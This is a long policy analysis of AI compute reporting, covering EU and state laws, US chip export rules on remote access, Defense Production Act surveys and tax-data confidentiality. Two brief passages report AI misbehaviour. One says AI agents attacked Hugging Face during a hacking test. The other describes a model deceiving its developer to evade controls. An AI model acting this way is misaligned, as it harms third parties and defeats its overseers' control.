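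A voluntary arrangement gives officials less information than a mandatory one. Developers with something to hide can stay out, and those who take part can withdraw if they dislike how the government uses their information. Banks have never had this way to resist new uses of their reports. The same order told the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting crimes committed with AI, but the Congressional Research Service describes this as a separate task, not as a use for developers' information.

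### Laws in force in December 2026

Some governments require reports by statute, which a new president cannot revoke.

| Place | Compute threshold | What developers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 operations | That a model has reached the threshold or will do so; serious incidents | In force |
| California | 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents; for larger developers, summaries of certain risk assessments | In force |
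| New York | 10^26 operations | Safety incidents | Main duties start January 1, 2027 |
| United States, federal | None | Nothing mandatory under the June 2026 order | Voluntary cooperation |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to compute reporting. A general-purpose model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. On the assumptions above, about 3,250 H100s could reach it in 90 days. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the amount of compute used, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission may also ask a developer for information to check compliance with the Act. Requests are therefore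 tied to the Act's aims, although those include much besides rogue AI. Officials must protect trade secrets.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Compute determines which developers it covers, but they don't have to report each training run. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic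 risk from models they use internally.

The public cannot obtain the California incident reports through a records request, but the office and the state's attorney general may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. The reports are of limited use for other purposes, less because of the sharing rules than because they contain little that would help anyone track chips.

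New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its oversight office is in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. The main duties start in January 2027, so there is no record yet of how the office uses the information.

### Proposals since the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia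 and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce.

These ideas fit the July attack better than compute reporting does. Officials who had received every training report required by the 2023 order would have known that OpenAI was building large models, but that was already public. To learn of the attack, they would have needed an inspector on site or a report of what the agents did in a test, which California now requires for some incidents. An attack by rogue agents can therefore strengthen the case for government oversight of AI without strengthening the case for counting chips. Export control officials have a more direct reason to count chips.

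## Are compute checks already used for export control?

The United States already requires companies that sell advanced AI chips to find out who uses them, including customers who only rent them over the internet. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, put the fullest version of these checks into force on November 19, 2026. The checks show what export officials want to know about compute and how they try to find it out, but they are not an example of officials using AI safety reports for another purpose, because BIS created them to keep American computing power from China.

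### From chips to customers

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) cites the modernization of China's military as the reason. Over the next four years, sellers had to know more and more about their customers.

| Date | Measure | What a chip seller had to find out |
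|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip controls | Whether the chips were going to China |
| October 2023 | Wider controls | Whether the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer was |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | The country of every buyer in the world, and how much compute each received in a year |
| May 2025 | Guidance | Whether a data center might train models for Chinese companies |
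| January 2026 | New policy on some chips for China | Who would use the chips remotely |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Who rents the chips, how much compute they get, and who owns them |

The 2023 controls also covered weaker chips and extended license requirements to 43 countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). But they did not clearly cover a Chinese company that paid a data center in Malaysia to run its work on chips the data center owned. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of American AI chips. National Law Review (2026) attributes this mainly to Chinese companies renting chips they could not buy, and partly to smuggling.

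The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule would have required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with limits that varied by country, and it added a control on the weights of some AI models. A customer could still have received small orders without a license, up to 26.9 million units a year of total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of a chip's computing power. The White House described this allowance as about 1,700 advanced chips.

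In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and instead issued guidance on remote access. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS would treat training a model for a Chinese company as a warning sign that the work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

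The January 2026 policy let BIS consider licenses for some chips bound for China case by case. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, one condition is that exporters give BIS the names of intended remote users. If that summary is right, the government was already receiving a form of compute report ten months before the remote access rule.

By then it was unclear which of the older controls still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers still needed a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. BIS did not require existing data centers to stop using chips they already had.

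### How the remote access rule works

Suppose an American company sells servers containing 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a Japanese company's data center in Japan, an American ally. The seller still needs a license if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

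The Japanese data center rents 400 of the chips to a company in Shenzhen and another 400 to a startup in Singapore that is training a model for a company in Beijing. Each customer gets about 6.3 million TPP. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so the startup's share counts too. That brings the total to about 12.7 million TPP, so the seller needs a license.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work between them or copy data as a single system. A digital connection is enough to link them, so moving one customer to a second building would not get around the rules.

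The seller cannot avoid the duty by staying ignorant, because the export regulations' broad definition of knowledge applies. To show that it lacks knowledge, the seller must get information about the data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to National Law Review, BIS included ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

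If the data center refuses to answer because its customers expect confidentiality, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The same presumption would apply if an honest data center had kept poor records.

The duty continues after delivery. If the Japanese data center starts with local customers and later takes on enough Chinese ones to pass the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the data center needs its own license. A seller that ships without a license must tell the buyer about this rule and keep a record of having done so. Data centers already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

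BIS decides applications case by case. It made one exception, for computing power used only to recommend products or content to users, as online shops and social media companies do. Anyone who uses the exception must send BIS the name of the Chinese or other covered company, the amount of total processing performance (TPP) and a description of the checks.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s pass it. National Law Review made the same calculation for newer chips.

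| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At $30,000 each, 758 H100s would cost about $23 million. They would fill 95 eight-chip servers, which at about 10 kilowatts each would draw roughly one megawatt before cooling. That is about a tenth of the size that BIS in 2025 told exporters to look at closely. The threshold is also less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance, but the allowance limited what one customer could receive in a year, while the new threshold measures the computing power that covered companies can use at any one time.

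The American safety reports of 2023 and 2024 would have begun at a far higher level, 10^26 operations in a training run. With the 40 percent utilization assumed for the 32,500-chip example, the comparison is:

- 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second;
- in 90 days they perform about 2.3 × 10^24;
- 10^26 is about 43 times as much, so the same chips would need more than ten years to reach it.

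They would need just over a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. The export threshold therefore covers customers far too small to train a leading model quickly. It can also miss customers who train slowly, because TPP measures the rate of computation, not the total. A Chinese company that kept 700 H100s busy for two years would stay below 12 million TPP and perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

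Unless BIS raises the threshold, smaller clusters will reach it with each new generation of chips, much as inflation caused the cash threshold to cover deposits of lower real value.

### Reports from five countries, and none from the United States

Companies keep most of the information gathered under the rule, so in banking terms it consists of records rather than reports. The data center checks its customers, the seller collects evidence of the checks, and BIS can demand that evidence.

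The main exception is that BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, however the chips will be used, because it thinks these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. No license is needed if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter reports to BIS every month.

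The second National Law Review (2026) article on the rule lists what these reports must contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are due on the first business day of the following month. BIS could add up the reports to keep a running inventory of the new chips that American companies install in the five countries, but it would not learn from them what anyone uses the chips for.

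The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because the chips in them have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new license requirement, though other laws might still stop it. The rule therefore leaves out the data centers that American officials could most easily inspect.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a partial remedy in June 2026. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). These reports would resemble banks' suspicious activity reports, which are mandatory.

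### The dispute over BIS's authority

WilmerHale doubts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that Congress gave BIS the power to impose all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control goods, software and technology, but a data center that rents out computing time sends the customer none of these. BIS had advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations).

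BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand its authority to cover cloud access. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026), but the Senate has not. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. A company that challenged the rule could point out that BIS had asked Congress for a power it now claims it already had.

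The government can answer that it is still regulating chips, since the license covers the sale of hardware to a data center and export law has long restricted sales based on the buyer's intended use. This argument is strong when applied to the seller in the Japanese example, but weaker when applied to the data center, which may have bought its chips lawfully years ago and now needs permission to sell a service. WilmerHale adds that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these data centers would break by continuing without a license.

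BIS went further and interpreted its 2023 controls as already covering some remote access, so that a seller has needed a license since then if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS encouraged companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review describes this as making the ban retroactive. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* relays a CNBC report that Nvidia had already adopted a similar rule and would not sell to customers renting more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

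The public had no chance to object before the rule took effect. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, citing the 2018 act, and invited comments for 60 days afterward, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Bank depositors, by contrast, could object to the 1998 "Know Your Customer" rule while it was still a proposal.

Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but the company says it follows the rules. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But officials were already working on one by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration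 Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, so the crisis, as in October 2001, brought forward a measure that already had supporters.

### Did officials borrow from banking?

According to WilmerHale, BIS's press release attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which had written it and directed that it be issued. The Treasury also runs FinCEN and OFAC, so its officials may have carried banks' customer checks over into the rule, but this is only an inference.

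Export control checks on chips are similar to bank checks. A chip seller must now question a data center about its customers and their owners, much as Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act requires an American bank to question a risky foreign bank. In both cases, American officials reach people abroad by requiring an American company to question its foreign customer, which may lose access to chips or dollars if it refuses to answer.

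These checks may have developed separately from bank rules, however. The regulations direct data centers to BIS's own know-your-customer guidance for exporters, in a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations. The definition of knowledge also comes from the Export Administration Regulations. Katten and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) both describe the checks in detail, but neither mentions bank rules as a model.

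A simpler explanation is also possible: the Treasury may have taken over the rule because it won an argument with the Commerce Department, without contributing any method from banking. Commerce promotes American exports, while the Treasury wanted a harder line on China. *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports* (Horsley, 2026) describes a long tug-of-war between them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that Commerce was slow to restrict Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid upsetting relations with China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, said it was unprecedented for the bureau to distance itself from its own rule, UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote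 access to AI chips* reports.

Evidence of borrowing is better for two other measures. BIS cited other industries' customer checks when it proposed in January 2024 that cloud providers verify their customers' identities. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to any business at least half owned by one or more of them. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) notes that this brought export controls into line with OFAC's 50 percent test for sanctions. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, after trade negotiations with China.

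The remote access rule resembles bank compliance rules, and the Treasury had a part in drafting it, but the evidence doesn't show that anyone copied bank compliance. Banks may also become involved through their loans to data centers. Katten advises lenders that finance data centers to check borrowers' customers and add export control terms to their loans. Banks that already look for suspicious export payments under the FinCEN and BIS alerts would then have another reason to ask about chips.

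### Malaysia's disclosures and the tracking of chips

American export controls have led another government to collect information about compute. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* reports that in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for high-performance AI chips of American origin that enter or leave the country. An analyst quoted in the article thought the trade ministry was trying to avoid becoming a target of the American controls.

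In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their use of power, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*|

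## Would compute reports be reused for industrial policy or law enforcement?

BIS already gathers information about compute for export control, so it would have an immediate use for reports that developers filed because of rogue AI. Whether the reports would be reused for industrial policy or law enforcement is harder to judge. Industrial policy is government help for chosen industries, through subsidies, tariffs, purchases or privileged access to scarce goods, and law enforcement here means investigating crimes other than breaches of export controls. The law behind the 2023 reports already allows the government to use such reports for industrial policy, but they would add little to what officials know. Police would find very little in them unless the government also required files on cloud companies' ordinary customers.

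### The survey power behind the 2023 reports

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president demand information from anyone, by regulation, subpoena or other means, when he thinks it necessary or appropriate to carry out the Act. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress added a sentence in 2003 confirming that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS now exercises the power for the president.

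If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided to study makers of data center cooling equipment, it would send each company a questionnaire, and its survey rules would require a full answer by the deadline. These surveys typically cover facilities, suppliers, customers, employment, finances, sales and research. A company asked which customers buy a certain product must name them, even if it has promised them confidentiality. If the company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a court to enforce it. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

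These surveys have broad aims. The rules mention policy recommendations to improve the "international competitiveness of specific domestic industries" and their ability to meet defense needs. The Act's definition of national defense includes energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the AI reports into this system and gave industrial reasons for them. Under the proposal in Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), officials would have used the reports to decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of large models or to support particular types, and to judge whether the defense industry needed investment. A BIS announcement listed "furthering America's technological leadership" among the aims, along with safety and protection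 from misuse.

BIS may have stressed industry because the Act gave it no power to collect safety reports for their own sake. Using the reports for industrial policy would not have legally expanded their purpose, but it would have surprised anyone who had heard only that they were for dangerous AI. Similarly, the sponsors of bank reporting talked about secret foreign accounts in 1970, but the clause covered every kind of crime.

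BIS tells companies that their individual survey answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding, but the regulations do not include that promise. The regulations do keep answers confidential unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security decides that the national defense requires disclosure. The Under Secretary also oversees export licenses. In January 2026 the holder of the post, Jeffrey Kessler, publicly defended the decision to sell some advanced chips to China.

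President Trump revoked the AI order in 2025, but BIS's general power to survey industry does not depend on it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* notes that nearly all of the Act's powers were due to end on September 30, 2025, unless Congress renewed them. Section 705 lasts two years longer, according to a copy of the Act on OMB.report. So even without a renewal, BIS could probably send AI developers another mandatory survey until September 2027.

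### Using chips for economic ends

The government has already used its control over chip sales for economic purposes. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia had to ship the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan could otherwise have gone to China without passing through American customs.

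Trump imposed a 25% tariff in January 2026 under a law on imports that threaten national security. It applies to certain advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains. Chips for American data centers are exempt, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *additional tariff imposed on imports of some semiconductors*. For chips bound for China, the tariff works much like a government share of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxed the chips as imports.

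In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related products, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The tariff would have brought in $600 million if it had applied to the full price of all these sales. The income did not last, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. About 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland.

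The sales also came with conditions that protected American buyers, so the terms served an economic aim as well as a military one. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and its exports could not reduce the production capacity available to Americans. Exporters had to certify that U.S. supply was sufficient, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

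The November 2026 rule on remote access gives American companies another kind of advantage. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American company build identical data centers in Malaysia. The Malaysian company's supplier needs a license for every shipment of advanced chips, while the American company's supplier only has to send BIS a monthly report. But WilmerHale points out that American-run data centers are not exempt from the restrictions on serving Chinese customers.

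BIS explains the difference by the risk that chips will end up in China, and it can investigate an American company more easily than a foreign one. But the economic effects could be large. Chips rented abroad supplied an estimated 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. If Chinese tenants have to leave, data centers in Southeast Asia will need to replace them, and a researcher in Singapore told the newspaper that only American firms could match the lost demand. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose customers include ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 percent of its clients by mid-2027.

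A rule that BIS presented as a security measure could therefore let American companies rent more chips, perhaps at lower prices. That does not prove that officials wanted this result. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia, the largest American chip designer, $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year, which would be odd if the policy were meant to favor American industry. But Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue, because other customers were waiting for chips.

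### What a compute report would add

None of this depended on reports from AI developers. BIS's one mandatory survey of them, in January 2024, was almost two years old when Trump approved the H200 sales. Officials needed control over sales to collect a tariff or favor American buyers. In the terms Farrell and Newman used for dollar payments, the chip deals depended on the "chokepoint," the power to cut off access, while compute reports would strengthen the "panopticon," the power to gather information.

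Officials also have other sources of information about chips. Importers claim tariff exemptions for particular uses. Applicants for licenses to sell to China describe their customers and American supply, and exporters to five countries report every month. Listed companies publish their sales. Congress may soon add another source. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* expected the annual defense bill to require chip tracking.

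The main thing officials lack is a regular account of which developers use chips inside the United States and what those developers plan next. The 2024 proposal would have supplied some of this, because it would have required companies to report large training runs and clusters planned for the following six months.

Suppose five developers told BIS they would need a total of 300,000 more chips by summer. Officials could use that figure to question a chip company's claim that exports to China left enough for Americans. They could also see which developers were short of chips and plan support for them. A developer hoping for help might welcome this, while a rival might worry that officials would use its plans to favor a competitor.

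Industrial policy is a strong candidate for reuse of compute reports, judging by the conditions that made bank reporting easy to extend. The legal basis covers industrial policy, BIS would hold the reports, and the companies would do no extra work. The companies could hire lawyers and lobbyists to resist, but some would expect to benefit, so they would probably not resist together. The main reason for doubt is that the reports would be useful for only a few decisions.

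### Three files compared

For law enforcement, the content of the reports matters more. The table compares the suspicious activity reports that banks file now with the two kinds of information that BIS proposed to collect in 2024.

| | Suspicious activity report | Training-run report | Cloud customer file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it describes | A person or firm the bank suspects | The developer or cluster owner that files it | Every customer, suspected or not |
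| Personal details | Name, address, date of birth, identity numbers, occupation | Who owns and holds the model's weights | Name, address, owners, card or account number, email, telephone and internet addresses |
| What happened | Dates, amounts, type of suspected crime, written account | Training plans, security measures, results of red-team tests | When the customer opened the account and how it pays |
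| Who holds it | FinCEN, with searches by 464 agencies | BIS | The cloud provider |
| Number | 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025 | About 60 notices a year if 15 companies file | One for each customer |

A suspicious activity report is close to an accusation, because the bank has picked out a customer, explained what looks wrong and often named a possible crime. Investigators can start a case from one, and about one in ten IRS criminal cases in 2025 began that way.

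A training-run report contains no accusations, and only a few crimes would show up in it. A company that told investors it was training a huge model while telling BIS it had no such plans might be committing securities fraud. Details of who holds a model's weights might help in a trade-secret theft case. They would be less useful for export control than before, because in November BIS formally removed the one control on model weights that the Biden administration had added.

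The reports might also expose tariff evasion, but BIS's 2024 proposal covered only clusters of about 101,000 H100s or more. Suppose an importer brings in 5,000 chips worth $30,000 each, claims the exemption for American data centers, and sends them abroad, avoiding $37.5 million in tariffs. Customs officials could not detect this by looking for a missing cluster in the reports, because an honest importer of 5,000 chips would not appear in them either.

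The results of red-team tests could be the most useful part of the reports to a prosecutor. If a model helped someone commit a serious crime, the results might show that the developer knew the model could do so. But developers who expected prosecutors to read the results might test less thoroughly or write them up less frankly, which would weaken the reports as a defense against rogue AI.

A cloud provider's file on its customers resembles a bank's file on its depositors. It could help investigators find hackers, people who pay with stolen cards, or fraudsters who run fake websites. The original purpose of Trump's 2021 order was to find hackers, so using the file that way would not expand its purpose, but using it to look for drug dealers or unauthorized immigrants would.

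Under the November 2026 rule, foreign data centers are expected to run narrower checks on their customers. These checks concern ownership and control by people in China and other covered countries (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), so police would learn little from them about ordinary crime.

### What police can already get

Police can already get most of what a cloud customer file would contain. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, they can use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, log-in times, internet addresses and means of payment, including a card or bank account number. They do not have to tell the customer. For more detailed usage records, they need a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation. For the contents of the account, such as code, data and messages, they generally need a warrant.

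Investigators can also subpoena a developer's own records of a training run. These would include far more detail than a quarterly notice to BIS.

New rules would therefore help police mainly in other ways. Providers would have to verify foreign customers' identities, so fewer subpoenas would produce a false name. They would also have to keep those details for two years after an account closed, so fewer subpoenas would yield no records. A central database would let police search for a suspect without knowing which company to ask.

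That ability is less useful for computers than for bank accounts. In August 2001 the FBI would have had to ask thousands of banks about the hijackers. An investigator tracing a cyberattack usually has an internet address, and public registers show which company controls it, so one subpoena may be enough. The harder cases involve foreign resellers, whose customers the American provider may not know, and a database of false names would not identify them.

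Searching records also does not replace visiting the site. In December 2025 an American export control officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to the indictment described by Mint, someone had moved the stickers from the real servers to dummies, and the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. A company willing to do that would also have filed false reports. The evidence came from the visit, although a reported inventory would help an officer know what to look for.

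### The case against the comparison with banks

The history of bank reporting may be a poor guide to police use of compute reports because the two systems differ so much in who has to file. FinCEN receives reports from hundreds of thousands of filers, while BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover at most 15, all "well-resourced technology companies".

Compute reports also reveal less about individuals. Most bank reports name people, many of whom have only handled a lot of cash, whereas a training-run report names a corporation and describes a project. It may include a few employees' names, but nothing about how they spend money, whom they support or where they travel. Justice Powell warned that financial transactions can reveal a person's associations and beliefs, but the number of chips in a cluster does not.

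Money is also involved in almost every crime committed for profit, so a drug investigator, a tax inspector and a counterterrorism analyst can all use the same bank report. Few crimes involve an AI training run on 32,500 chips, so a detective who searched 60 notices a year for a suspect's name would almost never find it. Police departments would have no reason to ask for access, and BIS would have no reason to build them a search tool. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would email their notices to BIS.

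Compute reports would also face tighter legal limits than bank reports. The Bank Secrecy Act expressly allows use in criminal investigations, but the Defense Production Act does not. Before BIS could give a company's answers to a local police force, the Under Secretary would have to find that withholding them would harm the national defense. An official who willfully disclosed them without that finding could go to prison for up to a year. Ordinary police work therefore seems unlikely to become a regular use of training-run reports.

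### How the differences could disappear

But most of these differences come from choices that officials could change. BIS's proposal covered individual citizens, permanent residents and anyone else in the United States, as well as companies. Only high costs would have kept individuals and small firms out. A lower threshold would bring in more organizations, as this table shows, using the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of 32,500 H100s for a 90-day run.

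| Reporting threshold (operations) | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,500 | About $975 million |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | About $98 million |
| 10^24 | 325 | About $10 million |
| 10^23 | 33 | About $1 million |

Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford the last two rows, especially if they rented the chips. The 2023 order already used a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, and BIS planned a separate survey for those models. Cheaper compute has the same effect as a lower threshold, unless BIS updates the number as it expected to.

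Supporters of AI safety have also asked for wider coverage. In its response to the 2024 proposal, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, recommended broader quarterly reports and a registry of large collections of chips (Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). A registry would help officials notice a developer that hadn't reported. Export control officials, tax inspectors and anyone else with access could also use it to see where the chips were.

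A lower reporting threshold would weaken only part of the case against the comparison with bank reporting. More of the reporting organizations would lack lawyers and lobbyists, so they would be less able to contest a new use of their reports. But a report on a university's training run would still describe a research project, which would interest few police officers.

Checks on every cloud customer would be a much bigger change. The largest cloud providers have millions of customers, including individuals who rent a single machine for a few dollars. The January 2024 proposal would have required providers to collect basic details from all of them but verify only the foreign ones. An official trying to catch fraudsters could argue for verifying the Americans too. If a later rule then required providers to send the files to the government, or to report suspicious customers as banks do, the result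 would closely resemble the bank system.

Each of these steps needs new information from customers or new work from companies, and bank reporting proposals that needed either often failed. Cloud customers might protest, as depositors did against the "Know Your Customer" rule. But Trump's 2021 order still gives the Commerce Department a basis for identity checks on foreign customers, so the first step would not need a new statute.

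### Which use is likeliest

The following ranking is a judgment, because no country has collected training-run reports for long enough to show how officials use them. It assumes that the United States requires reports like those proposed in 2024, with the same legal basis and thresholds.

**1. Export control is the most likely use.** BIS would both receive the reports and enforce the controls, so it would not need to send the information to another agency. The Assistant Secretary for Export Administration signed the 2024 proposal, and her office already wanted to know who had large clusters, where they were and who held the weights. This use would become less likely if Congress gave the reports to a different agency and forbade using them for export control. It might also become less likely if Washington and Beijing settled their dispute over chips, since BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule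 after trade talks in 2025.

**2. Industrial policy comes close behind.** The law already permits this use, and BIS gave it as a reason for requiring the reports. It ranks lower because officials can run tariffs, sales conditions and preferences for American buyers without knowing much about individual training runs. It could overtake export control if chips or electricity became so scarce that the government began rationing them. Another part of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before others. To use that power on chips, officials would want to know who had them and what they were being used for.

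**3. Law enforcement is a much less likely use.** A few prosecutors might want the reports in cases of fraud or theft of trade secrets, but most police would find them useless and could get better evidence by subpoena. If the government required files on every cloud customer, police use of those files would be more likely than use for industrial policy, because names, payment cards and internet addresses are more useful to detectives than to economic planners.

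A disaster could also make reuse for law enforcement more likely. If criminals used a reported model to kill many people or shut down a hospital system, prosecutors would ask BIS for the developer's test results. The Under Secretary could then reasonably find that withholding them would harm the national defense, which would allow BIS to share them without Congress changing the law.

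## Which limits could keep compute reports to one purpose?

Developers' reports are confidential, but the Under Secretary's power to release them is broad enough to defeat that rule. Congress wrote stricter rules for tax returns and census answers, and the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed on strict rules for nuclear information. All three sets of rules are old enough to judge by their record.

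### Tax returns

In 1976, after President Nixon's White House had tried to harass the people on its "enemies list", Congress rewrote Section 6103 of the tax code to make tax returns, and what the government learns from them, confidential by default. Judge Edwards (2026) explained in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* that the exceptions Congress listed cover some criminal investigations, terrorism, emergencies, court proceedings and the search for fugitives.

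An official investigating a crime unrelated to tax must ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in writing for tax information. The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the law under which the official is investigating, and why the information matters. The IRS may share the information only with staff who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, and they may use it only for that investigation. Officials can use such a request to get names and addresses, but not other information that taxpayers report about themselves, such as income. Police no longer have to make this kind of request to search bank reports.

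For years the IRS held that the exception did not allow requests for an address alone, and a 1999 memorandum required a change in the law before the agency gave information to the immigration service. In April 2025 the IRS reversed its position and signed an agreement with the Department of Homeland Security that let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ask for the addresses of people under criminal investigation for failing to leave the country after a final order of removal.

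ICE then sent a file on about 1.28 million people, and the IRS processed it by computer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS mostly looked for names and taxpayer numbers that matched its own records. It accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even though some of the addresses read "Unknown Address". The IRS released 47,289 addresses, and the government told a judge that one ICE employee had received them.

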